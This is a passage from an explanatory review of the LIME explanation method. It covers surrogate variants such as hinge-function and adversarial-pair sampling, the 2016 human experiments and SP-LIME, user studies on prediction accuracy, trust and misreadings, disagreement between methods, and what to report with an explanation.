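| Naive Bayes | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random forest | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Neural network | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

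The bends cut the error by 38% for the random forest, whose output changes in steps, but by only 5% for the neural network. Shrestha and colleagues report an average reduction of 32% relative to LEMON across all kernel widths and models. Their results include exceptions to their claim that HF-LIME had the lowest error throughout. For example, for the neural network on the breast cancer data at the default kernel width, HF-LIME's error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228.

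LIME's typical error of 0.57 for the neural network is very high. The outputs are probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have a typical error of at most 0.5. LIME fitted its surrogate to samples from the whole range of the data, but the test used samples from the ball around the instance. A surrogate can fit samples from the whole range reasonably well and still be less accurate than a constant within the ball.

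Shrestha and colleagues state that hinge functions are about as interpretable as a linear regression, but they didn't test this with users. The published procedure for turning the curve into an explanation can also give a feature's effect the wrong sign, because it combines the coefficients of all the hinges that belong to the same feature. For the absolute value of x, both hinges have a coefficient of 1, so the combined number is positive everywhere, but when x is negative, the output falls as x rises. The fidelity test scored only the curve, which has the right shape, so it didn't check the number shown to the user.

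### Adversarial pairs

*ABLE* keeps a linear surrogate and changes what it learns from. Like the boundary sampling of Laugel and colleagues, it concentrates on the place where the predicted class changes. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw 150 points close to the instance by adding a little random noise.
2. Use an adversarial attack, a search for the smallest change that alters a model's prediction, to push each point just across the decision boundary. A second attack pushes it back, which gives a pair of points on either side of the boundary.
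3. Fit a logistic regression to the resulting 300 points. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The explanation is therefore as easy to read as LIME's, but, like boundary sampling, it only describes which features separate the instance's class from the nearest other class.

The developers tested four versions, each using a different attack, on 18 neural networks (three types on each of six datasets). The average R² was 0.906 for the best version and 0.831 for the worst, compared with 0.502 for LIME. One of the four versions had the highest score for 16 of the 18 networks. LIME had the highest score for one of the other two, with 0.946 for a network trained on the Adult income data.

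These averages exaggerate the difference, because the researchers scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. *ABLE*'s points lie within 0.2 of the instance, after scaling every column to a standard deviation of 1. With the 30 columns of the breast cancer data, each value moves by only about 0.04 standard deviations. Most networks are nearly linear over such a short distance, whereas LIME's samples cover the whole range of each column. As in the example with x², a large part of the gap could come from the size of the neighbourhood. The high scores are also somewhat surprising, because the surrogate is trained only on class labels at the boundary but tested on how well it matches the network's probabilities around the instance. An independent replication that uses the same test points for every method would settle both questions.

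The same experiments tested three other variants independently of their developers. GLIME scored 0.502, the same as LIME. US-LIME, which favors samples the model is uncertain about, scored 0.516, and CALIME, which samples from a causal graph, scored 0.612. Neither better stability nor more selective sampling brought much fidelity by this measure.

Three of the four versions of *ABLE* need the model's gradients, so they can't explain a random forest or a model behind a web service. The fourth, which scored 0.831, needs only the model's outputs. It took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. The paper reports that the fastest version uses 300 model queries, but that counts only the points in the final fit, not the work of finding them.

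The developers of the new surrogates ran nearly all of these comparisons themselves, and no surrogate did best in every one. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested also using the estimate of faithfulness to choose the type of surrogate for each case, but left this to future work. A user can do this by fitting a linear model and a small tree to half of the samples that LIME has already scored, then comparing their errors on the other half. If the tree does no better, the linear explanation loses little. If the tree does much better, the features probably interact, and its first few splits show which ones to test together.

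## What people conclude from LIME explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to help people decide whether to trust a model, so in 2016 they ran three experiments in which participants used explanations to judge or repair models that relied on irrelevant clues. Later studies examined whether explanations help people predict what a model will do, and how people choose when two explanation methods disagree.

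### The human experiments of 2016

The first experiment used two versions of the classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was trained on the original posts and the other on a cleaned copy without many of the headers and names that give away the class. To test both versions outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject.

| Training posts | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
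|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

In one experiment, the classifier with the higher test accuracy was the worse of the two. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion compared the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy word-removal method, and the posts were chosen either at random or to be varied. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four, and best with LIME and varied posts. Since the greedy method also worked, much of the benefit may come from seeing any sensible list of words. No group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment didn't measure how much the explanations added.

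In the second experiment, crowd workers repaired the worse classifier. Ten workers each read ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, and showed explanations of each new classifier to five more workers. A third round produced 250 classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier, and accuracy improved considerably on the web pages, which the workers never saw. The workers only had to recognise words that have nothing to do with religion, so the explanations had to list the misleading words, but their coefficients could have the wrong sizes or signs.

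The third experiment used a deliberately bad image classifier. It learned to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course first saw ten predictions, including a husky in snow labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow labeled a husky. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations.

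| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that LIME can expose a crude false clue, at least when the clue fills a visible part of the picture. But the experiment had no control group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations. It also didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so the explanations may have made students more sceptical in general rather than better at telling good models from bad ones. None of the three experiments tested whether people notice when an explanation misdescribes the model.

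### Submodular pick: choosing which explanations to show

Nobody has time to read thousands of explanations. The method that chose the varied posts, submodular pick (SP-LIME), selects a few that together cover the most important features. It first explains every instance in a collection, then gives each feature j an importance

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_{ij}|}$$

where w_ij is the feature's coefficient in the explanation of instance i. The coverage of a set V of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them:

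$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i \in V : |w_{ij}| > 0\right] I_j$$

The bracket equals 1 if feature j appears somewhere in V and 0 otherwise, so a feature counts only once. Here is an invented example with five posts, in which every non-zero coefficient is 1:

| Post | "Posting" | "Host" | "Re" | "church" | "faith" | Coverage alone | Gain after picking post 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
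| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.83 | picked |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.41 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.41 | 1.41 |
| Importance | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | | |

SP-LIME picks post 2 first because it has the highest coverage. Posts 1 and 3 would then add nothing new, so it picks post 4, which covers the rest of the five words. Two posts chosen at random would cover all five words only one time in ten. Picking the largest gain at each step doesn't always find the best set, but it guarantees at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible coverage. SP stands for "submodular pick", and "submodular" is the mathematical term for diminishing returns, where a post adds less coverage the more posts have already been picked.

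In the word-removal experiment, workers who saw explanations chosen by SP-LIME removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 for workers who saw randomly chosen ones, and their classifiers did better on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users who had to choose between two random forests with nearly equal validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five points apart. SP-LIME's advantage over random selection was largest when the simulated users saw only a few explanations.

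SP-LIME has to explain every item in a collection before it can choose which explanations to show. For 1,000 posts at 5,000 samples each, that takes five million model calls. The coverage formula also does not account for how well each surrogate fits, so SP-LIME may select an unfaithful explanation because it lists unusual features. Ribeiro and colleagues left applying SP-LIME to images for future work, since a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another.

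### Can people predict the model better?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted again. In the other test, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited input, before and after seeing an explanation of its prediction for the original input. Hase and Bansal balanced the data so that students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer.

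| Data | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME, in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (text) | 62.7% | +0.99 | −8.6 to 10.6 | 0.83 |
| Census records (table) | 70.7% | +11.25 | 2.4 to 20.1 | 0.014 |

The result for tables comes from only 179 responses and was the only clear improvement among ten combinations of five methods and two datasets. Even if no method had any effect, ten independent tests would have about a 13% chance of producing at least one p-value this low. The text result is too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit.

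LIME can fail at this task. In one example, the model rated a short film review positive, and LIME gave all five listed words coefficients below 0.04, with an intercept of 0.91. A student would conclude that none of the words mattered much, but changing three of them turned the prediction negative.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave 173 crowd workers a more active task. The workers guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to change the prediction without changing the guest's experience. They practised on 20 reviews, with highlighted words in most groups, and took the test on ten others without highlights. There were seven groups of about 25 workers. Two groups worked with a logistic regression and five with BERT, a language model from 2018. The table shows the results for the five BERT groups:

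| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Predictions changed in practice | Predictions changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Coefficients of a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same, plus a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

LIME didn't help with either task, though its lower score in the test could be due to chance. Workers did pay attention to its highlights, making 57% of their first deletions and 67% of their first substitutions in the top fifth of highlighted words, but these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words from the other methods. LIME's coefficients may have been of little use for new reviews because they describe one review at a time. The linear imitation is a single model of all reviews, so workers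 could apply what they learned from one review to the next.

More recent work suggests that the best format depends on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 participants predict a neural network's output using linear weights, decision rules or both. Weights helped most with wine quality, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were nonlinear. The study tested global explanations rather than LIME's local ones, but its results are another reason not to generalise from one census dataset.

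### Ratings, trust and misreadings

Students in Hase and Bansal's study gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods, at 4.78 out of 7 for text and 5.36 for tables, but the researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. In a pilot study for *LIMEtree* (2020), the tree-based variant, every participant found LIME easy or very easy to use, yet they performed worse with it than with LIMEtree. The paper attributes this to overconfidence.

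These findings weaken comparisons based only on ratings. Tan and colleagues asked people to score explanations of wrong image predictions, and LIME averaged 2.33 compared with 3.42 for their own method, GLIME. Participants preferred GLIME's explanations, but the ratings don't measure whether they understood the model better.

Explanations can also increase trust in wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paired people with an AI of similar accuracy on three datasets. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct, and didn't improve the pair's accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model on 320 participants. The type of explanation affected how often they followed the AI (p = 0.03) but had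 no detectable effect on their accuracy (p = 0.44).

Two works from 2025 include LIME itself, but they provide evidence about users' impressions, not about how accurate the users were. In a pilot study reported in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians found that LIME's explanations increased their trust, particularly when the listed features agreed with their clinical knowledge. Such agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful one can also list plausible symptoms. Clinicians in the accompanying workshops said the charts could be confusing and slow to read, especially when they had to judge how several features combined. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) asked students whether written feedback based on LIME and other methods helped them judge the feedback's suggestions and decide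 how to study. The paper notes that the presentation may have influenced their answers.

Technical training doesn't prevent misreadings. A 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, cited in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people about several kinds of explanation, including SHAP bar charts, which look much like LIME's. Participants usually read correctly what an explanation showed, but when they wanted to know something it didn't show, they often made up a plausible rule to answer the question. A typical mistake with such charts is to infer from a feature's negative bar which way to change its value. With LIME's binned columns, this inference can be wrong even for a linear model, because the bar's sign reflects how the value's bin compares with the other bins.

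### When LIME and another method disagree

A practitioner who runs a second explanation method may get a different answer. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said that the numbers from different methods aren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

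Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into scores. Suppose LIME ranks income (+), debt (−) and age (−), while KernelSHAP ranks income (+), age (+) and debt (−). Feature agreement is 1, because both list the same three features. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only income has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement is 2/3, because age has opposite signs. Feature agreement can be high by chance when the lists include most of the features. On COMPAS, which has seven features, two random lists of five would average 0.71.

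Disagreement between the methods varied with the type of data. The rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 for photographs, while LIME's correlation with the other methods was only about 0.4 to 0.6 for news articles. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause, since the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations settled. They suggest that complex models make it harder for any method to find the true explanation. But LIME, Shapley values and gradients measure different quantities, so two explanations can disagree even when both are accurate.

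In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS. When they saw a disagreement, they often chose an explanation because of its method's theory or publication date (33%), because it matched their intuition (32%), or because they considered LIME and SHAP right for tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition is risky when the aim is to find a model's faults. In the husky test, someone who expected the classifier to look at the animal would have rejected the explanation showing that it relied on the snow.

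Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86%, for responses that showed arbitrary rules or no answer, represents 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. That would spare practitioners from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree on an unfaithful explanation. Measuring how the prediction changes when one disputed feature is changed gives better evidence about that feature.

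### What to report with a LIME explanation

A bar chart alone gives a reader no way to tell a reliable coefficient from noise. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) offers a template for documenting explanation methods, with a completed sheet for LIME. A sheet of that kind describes the method in general, so each explanation also needs its own details:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The model version, the class, the output and its scale (probability or log-odds) |
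| Parts | How LIME divided the input, how many parts there were, and the replacement value or bin edges |
| Samples | The number of perturbed samples, the sampling rule and the random seeds |
| Regression | The distance, the kernel width and its formula, the ridge penalty, and the rule for selecting parts |
| Repeats and spread | The number of runs with different seeds, and each coefficient's average and standard deviation |
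| Sensitivity | The coefficients at half and double the kernel width |
| Fit | Weighted R² and typical error on samples not used in the fit, and the outputs of model and surrogate for the instance |
| Direct checks | The model's output after removing each top-ranked part alone |

For an invented spam filter that gives a comment a probability of 0.93, the main results from ten runs of 5,000 samples might look like this:

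| Word | Average coefficient | Standard deviation across runs | Spam probability without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "channel" | 0.41 | 0.006 | 0.38 |
| "visit" | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.91 |
| "my" | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.93 |

Suppose weighted R² on fresh samples is 0.75, the typical error is 0.12, and the surrogate's output for the comment is 0.84. A reader can then see that "channel" matters by every measure and that the sign of "my" is probably noise. "Visit" has a stable coefficient, but removing it from this comment barely changes the prediction, so it may matter only when other words are also missing. The coefficients are not an exact breakdown of the prediction, since the surrogate gives 0.84 and the model gives 0.93.

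The report should also state plainly which questions the explanation doesn't cover, for example "these numbers do not show which change would reverse the decision". Some evidence suggests that such statements help. In the interviews by Xuan and colleagues, access to further explanations didn't reliably correct a misreading. They then built a chatbot that flags questions that go beyond an explanation, gives the reason, and supplies a more suitable explanation. In an online study with 316 participants, it significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The study used SHAP and another method, so the approach still needs testing with LIME.
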